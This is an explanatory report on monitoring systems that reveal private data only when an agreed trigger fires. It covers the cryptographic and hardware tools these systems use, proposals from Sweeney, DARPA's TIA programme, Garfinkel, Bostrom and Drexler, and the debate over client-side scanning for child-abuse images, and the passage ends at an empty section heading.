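# Monitoring that releases information only on agreed triggers

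## What it means to release information only on an agreed trigger

Some monitoring systems run software over private data and reveal nothing to any person unless the data meet a condition set in advance. Engineers have designed such systems for encrypted messages, stored photos, AI services, synthetic DNA orders and arms inspections. They aim to find the dangerous item without exposing the rest of the data.

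Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, illustrated the idea in a 2018 talk with a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer could find out by opening the bag, but would invade the owner's privacy by seeing everything else inside. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. A dog that never erred would reveal only whether each bag contained a bomb. Garfinkel uses the example to argue for a broader programme of less intrusive surveillance.

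### The parts of a trigger-based system

The bag is the data source, and the dog is the detector, which examines the private data. The trigger is the condition the detector looks for, in this case the scent of explosives. The release is whatever gets out when the detector finds that condition, and the recipient is whoever gets it. The overseer is someone who can check that everything else works as agreed. The bag's owner can do much of the overseeing on the spot, by seeing that a dog and not a person went through the bag and hearing whether it barked. In the systems this report covers, the detector is software. People whose data it reads have no such plain evidence of what it did, and a good deal of engineering goes into making up for that.

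The amount of information released varies a lot, even within one service. A dog's bark is a single bit of information, but it leads the officer to open the bag, so a false alarm exposes all of an innocent traveller's belongings. A recent commercial design usually releases only the alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers whose prompts and responses the company has promised not to keep. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions. When they find some, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see the content only if the customer shares it. The exception is images flagged as apparent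 child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

That preview described the trigger and the overseer in the least detail. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the same month, notes that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe or published an independent audit of its design.

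A trigger can also depend on earlier events. For example, a bank could flag a running total that passes a limit even though no single payment does. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of monitoring. At each time step $t$, the monitored system produces an output $\sigma_t$, while the monitor keeps a hidden state $\mu_t$ that records whatever matters from earlier steps. A flag function $\phi(\mu_t, \sigma_t)$ returns "true" when the rule forbids that combination, and an update function gives the next state, $\mu_{t+1} = \delta(\mu_t, \sigma_t)$. The protocol counts as private if, at every step, each side learns the value of $\phi$ and nothing beyond what that value implies. This definition doesn't require the rule itself to be justified, so a $\phi$ that flagged every mention of an opposition party would also satisfy it.

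### How the design differs from retention, warrants and statistics

A company can instead collect everything and restrict who may look. Anthropic did this in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that business customers who wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had to accept 30 days of retention. Approved reviewers could read flagged conversations through a logged process. (Anthropic has since said it will let eligible customers hold the data on their own servers.) Retention relies on a rule about access to protect conversations, which stay readable the whole time, so a thief or a court could obtain them. In 2025 a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased.

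With a warrant, investigators start with a named suspect and open that person's data. A trigger-based system examines everyone's data for a certain kind of content, so its reach is much larger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports from the company to the US clearing house for child-exploitation reports in the same period. The ratio means little in itself because requests and reports are different units, but it gives a sense of how much more widely a system reaches when it looks for content instead of starting with a suspect.

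The remaining related approach publishes only statistics. Differential privacy, the standard technique, adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can work back to an individual. Brandão and Peralta, in *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography to Complement Differential Privacy*, give the example of a hospital that has 123 patients of a certain age and diagnosis and answers a researcher's query with 119.5. The researcher loses very little accuracy. This approach cannot work for a system that has to pick out one dangerous order among millions, because the noise is meant to hide whether any particular record is in the data.

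### Five properties, in one messaging service

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for the aim of allowing an agreed use of information while preventing every other use. Secret ballots and sealed envelopes are old examples, and the paper also lists the bomb-sniffing dog. The designer has to decide who should be able to know what, when, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*). Enforcing that decision involves five properties.

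Suppose a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. The service must report one kind of file, known images of child sexual abuse, and child-safety groups supply a secret list of those images.

*Input privacy* means that the service can process the files without seeing them. In *SoK*, a survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted content, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) set a strict standard for input privacy, requiring that a message outside the reportable class still look like random data to everyone except the sender and recipient. They reject designs in which each phone sends the service a short code computed from every file, because the service could compute the code of a political meme and look up who had sent it. The list also needs input privacy, because publishing it would help people evade detection.

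*Output privacy* limits what the recipient of a report can work out from it. For example, under the agreement, a report can say that an account sent a listed image but cannot include the surrounding conversation. Brandão and Peralta warn that even the number of items two lists have in common may be sensitive. In its guidance *Homomorphic encryption (HE)*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) suggests limiting how many queries anyone may submit.

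*Input verification* is assurance that the inputs are genuine. The image must come from the account named in the report, so that a malicious recipient cannot frame a sender, and the list must contain only what it is supposed to. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that let outside groups certify the list and let the service prove that a particular lawful image is not on it.

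*Output verification* is assurance that the comparison ran as agreed. Without special tools, an auditor has to look at the data to check this, and then someone has to oversee the auditor, who now knows what the data contains. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Scheffler and colleagues partially address it with a protocol that eventually tells users when a false match has exposed their file.

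*Flow governance* concerns who can change the arrangement. If the service alone can add entries to the list, the system could later start reporting something new even if all the other properties hold. Trask and colleagues compare good governance to a safety-deposit box with several keys. In the messaging case, changing the list might require signatures from several child-safety groups.

These properties conflict with one another. Keeping the list secret protects it from evaders but also prevents users from inspecting it. The files the detector flags in practice also differ from those the parties mean to report, and none of the five properties closes that gap by itself. Scheffler and Mayer write $\tilde{C}$ for the intended class and $C$ for the measured one, and they call a scheme "partially client private" if it keeps every message confidential except those in $C$. When the detector flags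 a harmless photo by mistake, its sender loses confidentiality even though the system has kept its formal guarantee.

### The tools

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to state their problem clearly before they pick a technique, advice that Schneier (2025) quotes with approval in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*. The five properties are a fair way to state the problem, and no single technique provides them all.

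Encryption turns readable data into data that look random, and a key, in effect a long secret number, turns them back. Many systems use keys in pairs. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. A private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check against the public key. In pre-constrained encryption, a master key exists, but the setup lets its holder decrypt only what an agreed rule allows. All this relies on mathematical problems that people believe, perhaps wrongly, are hard to solve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its researchers, using an AI model, had significantly weakened a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers and had found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems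 then in use.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel of an image changes the whole code, and two different files practically never share one; Scheffler and Mayer put the chance at around 1 in $10^{38}$. A perceptual hash gives near-copies of an image the same or a similar code, so resizing a known image does not disguise it, but it also produces false matches. Published estimates of the false match rate range from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 million. Hashes also let someone commit to evidence without showing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme for checking AI agreements in which the inspecting side receives only signed hashes. The inspecting side can later demand that the other side put a random sample of the originals into a secure environment, which discloses results in a pre-agreed format.

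Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces. Suppose the secret is 100, on a scale that runs from 0 to 255 and then restarts at 0. The owner picks two pieces at random, say 180 and 230, and sets the third to 202 so that they add up to 612, which becomes 100 after subtracting 256 twice. Each of three computers gets one piece, and any two pieces together reveal nothing about the secret. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised the threshold version, which hides the secret as the height at which a random curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each party one point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so the designer's choice of curve sets how many parties must cooperate to recover the secret.

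Computers can also calculate with such pieces. To add two secrets, each computer adds the pieces it holds and sends nothing to the others. Multiplication is harder because the product of two parabolas is a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine. Three computers have only three points, so they must exchange more messages. Secure multiparty computation is the general name for protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the result. Private set intersection is a special case that would let two hospitals find the patients they share without revealing the rest. Speed has been the obstacle. Karimi and colleagues write that earlier cryptographic monitors often needed tens of minutes to check even simple rules. Their own monitor, which is spread over several computers, mostly takes well under a second per step, provided that every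 computer follows the protocol and only a minority try to pool their pieces.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data without the key. The result is also encrypted, so whoever holds the key decides who learns it. In the homomorphic monitors that Karimi and colleagues review, only the monitored party finds out whether it broke the rule, which limits their use to an inspector. The ICO adds that the technique protects data during the calculation, but not the result once someone has decrypted it.

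A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A customer could prove to a barman that they have a valid licence showing they are over the drinking age, without revealing their name, address or date of birth. An operator could prove in the same way that an answer came from data it had committed to earlier.

The detector can instead run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip built to keep code and data from the machine's owner and operator. Through remote attestation, the chip provides a signed statement of which software is running inside. The detector works on readable data within the protected area, which avoids most of the overhead of the cryptographic methods, but everyone has to trust the chip. Researchers have found many side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a chip's observable behaviour, and Scheffler and Mayer note that many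 of these extract encryption keys completely. Attestation also helps only those who can check it. Of the surveyed designs that used this hardware, 77% mentioned attestation, but in all but one of those only the server could verify it, not the user. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who builds such infrastructure, counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are difficult because attestation covers only one version of the software, and somebody has to decide whether to trust the next.

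### Where people disagree

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether to build the systems. Garfinkel, like Trask and colleagues, thinks that much of the conflict between privacy and security comes from crude tools, and that software in the dog's place can reduce it. Many civil-society groups consider scanning everyone's messages mass surveillance, whatever the scanner releases. Scheffler and Mayer classify the designs but endorse none of them, and they warn that any such system makes later surveillance easier to introduce. Others want more disclosure. They object that a label gives an investigator too little information, and that someone must keep the content so that people can examine it, as Anthropic's retention rule provides.

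The dispute is partly about whether a scan that reports nothing harms the person scanned in any way, a question courts have considered in cases involving sniffer dogs. It is also about whether mathematics or hardware can keep an operator who wants more information to the agreed condition, how often an alarm indicates something dangerous, and who may change the trigger once the system is running.

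## The case that people can be monitored without being exposed

People who favour trigger-based monitoring argue that the public can have both safety and privacy. Their argument developed in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials wanted to search commercial, travel and medical records for signs of terrorism. Supporters have since extended it to engineered pathogens and encrypted messages.

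### Selective revelation

In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance using Selective Revelation* (2005), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney proposed a surveillance system that normally works on anonymous data and receives more identifiable data only as evidence of a problem grows.

She modelled the system on the search warrant. An officer brings facts to a judge, some of them from an informant, and the judge asks how the informant knows and whether the informant is believable. In Sweeney's version, a data-mining algorithm takes the officer's place and databases take the informant's. The judge gives way to contracts with the organisations that collected the data and a policy that software enforces. A judge usually grants access or refuses it, whereas the software chooses which version of the data to release:

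| Stage of the investigation | Data the algorithm receives |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | Sufficiently anonymous |
| Unusual activity | De-identified (no names, but no proof of anonymity) |
| Suspicious activity | Identifiable |
| Problem suspected | Readily identifiable |
| Problem detected | Explicitly identified |

The designer of such a system has to prove that the data at the top of the table are anonymous and that the algorithm still works on them. One possible standard is k-anonymity, under which every record looks the same as at least $k-1$ others. The designer then works out which laws permit access at each level and when the algorithm needs more detail. A tamper-resistant log records who asked for what, why, and which version they got.

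Sweeney tried this on medical data. Hospitals, doctors and laboratories sent records to a public health agency, which looked for an unusual number of respiratory cases, a possible sign of a biological attack. Sweeney reports that an algorithm from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worked as well on the anonymous records as on the originals, but gives no figures. Evidence of an outbreak would trigger the release of the patients' identities under public health law. The method suited this task because an outbreak can be detected by counting cases, without knowing who the patients are. Anonymous data would be much less useful for detecting a lone plotter, who barely changes any count. Sweeney also acknowledges that selective revelation does not stop organisations from collecting the data.

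The phrase was older than her paper. In 2002 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started the Total Information Awareness programme, which it later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness. Its managers thought that people planning an attack would leave a recognisable pattern in records of purchases, travel and calls. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), their main example was the September 11 hijackers, who had taken flight lessons without much interest in take-off or landing and had bought one-way tickets late, with cash. Such actions could look suspicious in combination even if each was lawful.

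Robert Popp, who helped run the programme, explained its version of selective revelation in Technology Review's *Total Information Overload* (2003). An analyst would search for a pattern and at first get only statistics. The analyst would refine the pattern until it matched a handful of people, then take the results to a legal authority and ask for the names. A person would decide whether to release them, a step for which Sweeney later used software.

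DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists a budget of about $54 million for the main programme over three years and about $14 million for separate privacy research. The Palo Alto Research Center worked on a "privacy appliance" under a contract that InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study* put at $3.5 million. The device would sit between the analyst and the database, outside the government's control, where it would block queries that could identify ordinary citizens and log the rest.

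Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003 after a short, intense public controversy. The National Research Council reports that much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA), often under the same contracts but with new project names. Work on the privacy appliance ended, so the ban removed the safeguards while much of the surveillance research continued out of public view. Supporters can fairly call that a bad result, but it also suggests that the agencies did not consider the safeguards essential.

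The council also had technical doubts. Releases from two databases can each be safe alone but identify people when combined. K-anonymity offers no protection once an authorised user has the full linked records.

The idea nevertheless had support from different political camps. The civil-liberties group CDT and the conservative Heritage Foundation both carried a paper that recommended anonymisation, built-in permission rules and unalterable audit trails, and concluded that security and privacy "need not be traded off". Popp agreed. But his colleague Doug Dyer told a conference that "there has to be some trade-off", according to InformationWeek's *Total Information Awareness Project Undergoes First Test*.

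### Making the trade-offs smaller

Garfinkel takes a position between Popp's and Dyer's. In his 2018 talk he calls it implausible to deny altogether that trade-offs exist, but he thinks technology can make them smaller. He worries both that governments will know too much and that they will fail to stop small groups from using cheap, very destructive weapons.

Garfinkel describes two trade-offs, one between privacy and security, as in the example of the bag, and one between accountability and security. Police may want to keep secret how they choose people to search, because anyone who knows the rule can get around it. But secrecy prevents the public from checking whether the rule is fair, or whether officers follow it. He adds that even someone who cares nothing for privacy should want to ease these conflicts, because other people will block a proposal they find intolerable.

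He expects law enforcement to become more automated in any case, and he sees several advantages in this, though parts of it frighten him. Software can screen data so that officials see only what it picks out. It can also blur faces in police video before anyone watches. An auditor can often check how a program makes decisions by reading its source code, but cannot examine an officer's thinking this way. Software can reliably log what it does, whereas an agency has to trust human analysts to record their own actions. Software also has no personal motive to misuse the data, whereas NSA staff apparently spied on former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LOVEINT".

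Error rates are his most useful example. The law lets an officer act on "probable cause" or "reasonable suspicion", which implies some threshold of probability, yet nobody has good figures on how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. An agency can, however, test a face-recognition program on many known cases, and the public can then argue about how many false matches are too many. But the measured error rate is only as reliable as the test, which the agency often chooses. A fault in the program also recurs everywhere it is used, while officers make different mistakes from one another.

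Garfinkel also disputes the assumption that analysing data requires collecting it. Secure multiparty computation can find the phone numbers that appear near several crime scenes without revealing everyone else's. He cites a 2015 protocol that looks for tax fraud by comparing the purchases one company reports with the sales another reports, and reveals only the discrepancies. He believes the Estonian government has used it. For the conflict over accountability, he cites Joshua Kroll's work on zero-knowledge proofs. An agency could use these to prove that it was applying a rule the public had approved, and that the rule had certain fairness properties, without publishing details that would help people evade it.

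He is modest about all this. He calls his view "fairly non-expert" and presents the flawless dog as an idealised case.

### Why the stakes might demand it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks how much surveillance a very destructive technology might require. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could threaten severe punishment, but a few people would use the bomb whatever happened to them afterward. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly exceed one person in a million, which is more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

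Persuading some of the would-be attackers to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon will be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests giving each factor of ten in that number roughly the same probability. If the range starts at one and 8,000 people are willing to attack, the chance that there are enough of them is proportional to $\log_{10} 8000 \approx 3.9$. Halving their number lowers the logarithm to $\log_{10} 4000 \approx 3.6$, which reduces the chance by only about 8%. (Bostrom suggests 5% or 10%.) If deterrence and persuasion are not enough, and the materials are widely available, the remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing.

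Bostrom imagines a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. A human "freedom officer" receives the feed only if the software detects suspicious activity. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch anonymised footage, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten vote for further investigation. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder that a state could use it for other purposes.

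Bostrom writes that if the tag cost a hypothetical $140 or so per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% of output measured by purchasing power and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks that savings on crime could plausibly cover the cost.

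Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He treats the danger itself as an open question. He also deliberately says little about the downsides, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. But he argues that waiting could be risky, because a state would need years to build the system and might have only days after a dangerous discovery. It could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but then a later government would need only to turn it on, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests structured transparency as a safeguard, with several independent parties who must all consent before the system operates. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a design that resists abuse to some extent, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

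Bostrom needs a different kind of detector from Garfinkel's dog, which protects travellers because it rarely barks at a harmless bag. A state that could not risk missing a single plotter would set its software to react to slight suspicions, and its officers would watch many innocent people. Bostrom expects that, after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. So a trigger would protect privacy least when used against the dangers that make the best case for monitoring everyone.

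### Limits on what investigators can ask

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, tries to describe a system that could detect serious threats without permitting mass surveillance. In the essay *Security without Dystopia*, he argues that people who see only a choice between intrusion and vulnerability are making hidden assumptions about how information must flow, and he lists controls that designers can combine.

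A query budget limits how many questions investigators may ask. An office with a thousand queries a year could not query every resident of a city of a million people. Time windows can open recent data during an active threat while keeping older records sealed, or delay access to tactically sensitive facts until overseers review them. Multi-key permissions divide the power to approve a search among several parties, for example by splitting a decryption key with Shamir's threshold scheme. Overseers can also revoke permissions after an abuse.

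In Drexler's combined design, AI systems inside a secure boundary can access rich data and follow any clue, but they can report only identifiers of specific threats. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about the case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena would. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a narrower commercial version of this design, which by default gives the company only an alert's category and severity.

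However, the query budget restricts only the people, and the AI can examine everything. Protection against mass surveillance therefore depends on how narrowly the designers define a threat, and on whether information about anything else can get through the boundary. Drexler notes that governments already use some of these controls, for example in census statistics and arms inspections. He offers the combined system as a sketch, though, and reports no trial of it. He expects complexity, reliability and trust to become harder problems as such systems grow.

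### Scanning phones for images of child abuse

Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, defend client-side scanning, which examines content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They wrote that their paper did not represent government policy.

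They worry that end-to-end encryption stops services from detecting abuse as they do now. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 industry reports and passed 20,038 on to investigators. The agency credits such reports with more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews and the protection of more than 8,700 children that year, although the data do not link individual reports to convictions.

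Levy and Robinson distinguish seven patterns of abuse and argue that each needs its own design. For grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, they suggest a language model on the child's phone. The model would warn the child when a conversation became risky and encourage them to report it. In most cases, nothing would reach a moderator unless the child agreed. An offender might disable such a model on their own phone, but the child would have little reason to.

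To detect known abuse images, the phone would compare pictures with a secret list and send any match to a moderator. Levy and Robinson answer three objections that researchers had raised to a similar plan from Apple in 2021.

One objection is that somebody could make a harmless image that matches the list and send it to a victim. The reply is that a company moderator, the US clearing house and a national police agency would normally all check the image before any investigation. These checks should prevent most wrongful arrests, but they do less for the victim's privacy because strangers look at the picture.

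Another objection is that a government could secretly add other material to the list. Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection charities agree on one list and publish a single hash computed from all its entries. Changing any entry would change the hash, and a query would fail if the list in use did not match the published hash. The hash shows that everyone has the same list but not what the list contains, so independent auditors would have to inspect the images. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that legal barriers currently prevent such an audit, though they expect these barriers to be fairly easy to overcome. They also acknowledge that the public would still have to trust the charities to some extent.

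The remaining objection is that offenders will switch the scanner off. The scanner's proponents concede that determined offenders will evade it, but they expect it to catch less careful ones, some of whom might otherwise go on to commit worse crimes.

Levy and Robinson are very confident about the accuracy of perceptual hashes. They cite private tests in which PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash, produced about one false match in 50 billion and found more than 99% of listed images after ordinary edits. Outsiders cannot check these tests, and the results apply only when nobody is trying to fool the system. Levy and Robinson accept that current perceptual hashes are widely vulnerable to deliberate attacks, though they know of no real-world attack in over a decade of use.

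Levy and Robinson also reject a proposal that would release much less information, in which AI would judge accounts from metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often, and send the police only a suspicion. They doubt that a judge would approve an intrusive investigation based on a score that nobody could explain. They examine Facebook's system for finding spammers, scammers and fake or compromised accounts. At a setting where 95% of its flags were correct, it found only half of the abusive accounts. Its task was also easier than finding groomers, because about 5% of accounts were abusive and spammers contact thousands of people, whereas a groomer may contact only a few and try to look normal. They therefore argue that a label alone tells an investigator too little and that the police need to see the illegal content itself.

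They found "no reason" why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They did not fully analyze the security of any particular system, so they have answered known objections but have not shown that a specific design is safe.

### What the case has to assume

In its 2003 report to Congress, DARPA set conditions that any agency would have to meet before using its search tools. Testers would have to show that the tools were accurate, engineers would have to build in controls against abuse, and the agency would need effective oversight with clear accountability for misuse. The later proposals similarly depend on an accurate detector, a trigger that the operator cannot bypass, and an honest overseer.

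Cryptography and protected hardware help mainly with the trigger. They cannot make a suspicious pattern a better sign of terrorism or ensure that the people who write the rules mean well. A more accurate detector would also help a government that wanted to find its critics, so honest oversight matters more as the technology improves. In Popp's version, a human authority decides whether to release a name, while in Sweeney's, whoever writes the policy has largely made that decision before anyone knows the facts of the case.

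## The case that scanning everyone is mass surveillance whatever is released

Opponents of trigger-based monitoring object to the search itself, however little information it releases. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check iPhone users' photos for child abuse images. Two months later, fourteen security researchers made a detailed technical case against such searches in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent public-key cryptography. The paper called client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Bulk interception means monitoring the communications of a whole population instead of those of suspects. The researchers argued that any country that prohibits bulk interception must also prohibit client-side scanning of the whole population.

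### From the server to the phone

Many online services already scan what people upload. The company picks a perceptual hash function and gives it to an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images, such as the US clearing house. The organisation returns a list of its images' hashes, which it updates from time to time. When users send files to or through the company's servers, the company compares each file's hash with the list. Human reviewers can check suspected matches, and the company may report confirmed ones to the police, depending on local law. Some services instead use a machine-learning model, which can also flag pictures that nobody has catalogued.

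Client-side scanning begins with the same kind of list, which the company builds into its software and installs on every user's device through an ordinary update. The scanner checks files on the device. Suspected matches probably go to a server for a second automatic check, and then perhaps to a human reviewer. Later updates bring new versions of the list.

A server can search only what users have sent to it, under terms they accepted when they signed up. A scanner on a phone could read everything stored there, including notes the owner never meant to send or back up. For this reason Abelson and colleagues consider client-side scanning more invasive than earlier proposals to give governments a way into encrypted messages, which would have exposed communications but not the rest of the phone. Apple's plan covered only photos users were backing up to its cloud storage, but Abelson and colleagues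 replied that a small change to the software could remove that limit.

The company also gives up some advantages when it moves the scanner off its own servers. There it can keep the detection method secret, use as much computing power as it needs and compare millions of accounts at once, as spam filters do.

Scanning differs from wiretapping partly in cost. American police need a warrant for a wiretap, which in criminal cases is meant to be a last resort, and they have to stop listening when a call has nothing to do with the crime. The average wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Nobody could afford to tap everyone on those terms, and Abelson and colleagues regard the expense as one of the ways a democracy protects its citizens. Once a scanner is on every phone, an extra search costs very little.

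The comparison is also weaker because an officer on a wiretap hears innocent conversations, whereas a scanner that works as promised shows nobody the photos that don't match. Scanning is therefore bulk interception only if an automated check counts as interception, or if the installed system is judged by how much it could collect after a change of settings. Abelson and colleagues rely on both ideas, though the first is a matter of principle and the second depends on how engineers and governments behave.

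### Objections that a flawless scanner would not meet

Even if the detector made no mistakes and the cryptography released only true matches, the system would still search people whom nobody suspects. Abelson and colleagues judge it by principles for police access to phones, published in 2019 by a Carnegie Endowment study group that included former senior FBI and CIA officials. One principle allows access only after a legal process such as a warrant, so a scanner that runs on every phone fails this test. Abelson and colleagues consider scanning that needs a court's authorisation more consistent with human rights law, but they would still object to putting a dormant scanner on every phone to await a warrant, because attackers could exploit it in the meantime.

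Supporters reply that the police need a suspect before they can get a warrant, and that encryption hides the suspects. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports their claim that scanning devices is the only way to find abuse images exchanged over end-to-end encrypted services. That claim is too strong, because recipients can report what they receive, but two offenders who trade images willingly are unlikely to report each other. Supporters also cite the privacy of the children in the images, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that keeps a list of known abuse images, has urged the regulator Ofcom to keep giving weight to that privacy. Testing the software cannot settle whether a scan that leads to no report is itself a harm.

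The scanner would also serve someone other than the phone's owner, unlike antivirus programs and ad blockers, which examine files to protect the user. Abelson and colleagues describe client-side scanning as a spy in a space that people believed was theirs alone, and they expect people to write and store things less freely as a result. In October 2025, the encrypted messaging service Signal likened the EU's scanning plan to malware, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control is "like a malware on your device"*.

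Levy and Robinson's grooming detector is the best answer to this, because it serves the child who uses the phone. But it doesn't help to justify a scanner that reports the phone's owner to the police. Even a tool for families can harm the person it is supposed to protect. Abelson and colleagues describe a nudity detector that alerts parents, who might learn that their child is gay before the child has chosen to tell them. A controlling partner could learn about intimate pictures in the same way. The harm comes from a correct alert reaching the wrong person, so a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent it.

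Another objection is that a government could turn even an accurate scanner to other uses. To find dissidents, it might only have to add pictures of protest leaders to the list of images the scanner looks for. A software update could extend the search to text or voice. Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, a filter that China ordered onto all new PCs in 2009. The government presented Green Dam as protection against pornography, but the filter also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

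Supporters can fairly answer that a government could also change the list on a company's servers. Companies have scanned on their servers for more than a decade, with systems that ECPAT's *Joint Call on European Parliament* (2026) describes as "privacy-preserving". Levy and Robinson's published hash would also expose a secret change. Neither answer addresses the possibility that a parliament openly widens the list by passing a law. Cryptography cannot prevent that, and a perfect detector would make the new search more effective. The likelihood of governments doing this depends on politics, and the history of such lists and laws provides evidence about it.

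### Objections that evidence could settle

Abelson and colleagues also argue that the scanner would give attackers a new way into people's phones. Every phone owner would have to trust everyone who supplies the list or the updates, and a foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to bribe or hack those suppliers. The researchers point out that well-designed security systems have often failed because of a trusted insider, as when Edward Snowden, who helped maintain the NSA's technical security, leaked thousands of its secret documents. Attackers could also exploit the updates themselves, as French and Dutch police did when they took over Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, through its update server. Many makers of Android phones stop fixing security flaws once a model is no longer on sale, so the scanner would run on many phones that criminals can already break into.

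Three of the fourteen researchers returned to the subject this year, when the British government was seeking access to encrypted cloud backups. Landau, Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *The U.K.'s Plan for Electronic Eavesdropping Poses Cybersecurity Risks*, warn that such access could let hostile states reach the same data. They note that investigators found Chinese intruders in the networks of at least 80 countries. This shows that capable attackers are active, though cloud backups are a different target from a scanner on a phone.

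The danger a scanner adds depends a good deal on where engineers put it. An attacker who took over a scanner inside the operating system could copy all the phone's data or turn on the microphone. Green Dam had faults that let any website a user visited take control of the user's computer. Apple's design gave the scanner much less access to the phone, and Abelson and colleagues accept that this made a similar takeover far less likely. Supporters can also reply that regulators need not approve an unsafe scanner. According to Martin, Ofcom has said that its new child safety rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. Perfect cryptography would not stop a corrupt employee, but outside testers could examine a particular design and estimate the risk.

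Users cannot see what the scanner searches for. Publishing the images would be illegal, and publishing the hashes can also be harmful, because at least one researcher has recovered rough thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes, some clear enough to identify a person. The secrecy therefore protects victims as well as the police, but phone owners have to trust a list they cannot check. Before the UK passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, Signal complained of "opaque databases of banned speech" in *Standing firm against threats to private and safe communication*.

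Supporters would point to audits and to protocols that let outside groups certify a list without publishing it. Abelson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because even serious auditors have to trust that the targeted material is what its suppliers say it is. For accountability, they say, independent experts would need legal permission to examine the images, and users would eventually have to learn which of their files the scanner had flagged and what the authorities had received. These conditions are all possible in principle, and an outsider could check whether a given system met them.

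Effectiveness matters too, because European law permits an intrusion on privacy only if it is necessary and proportionate. In one experiment that Abelson and colleagues cite, researchers made barely visible changes to test images and got 99.9% of them past the kind of detector a phone would use. Levy and Robinson reply that scanners still catch careless offenders. Figures on convictions would help to resolve this disagreement, but in 2021 Abelson and colleagues complained that proper statistics on outcomes were not available.

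The fourteen researchers title one section "CSS Cannot Be Deployed Safely" (CSS is client-side scanning), but in their conclusion they say only that it is unclear whether anyone could deploy it securely enough for the loss of privacy to be proportionate. They ask for rigorous public testing before any government considers making a product compulsory. Good test results would weaken their engineering objections, but not their objection to searching everybody's private data without a warrant or suspicion, which they say "crosses a red line".

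### The messaging services and civil-liberties groups

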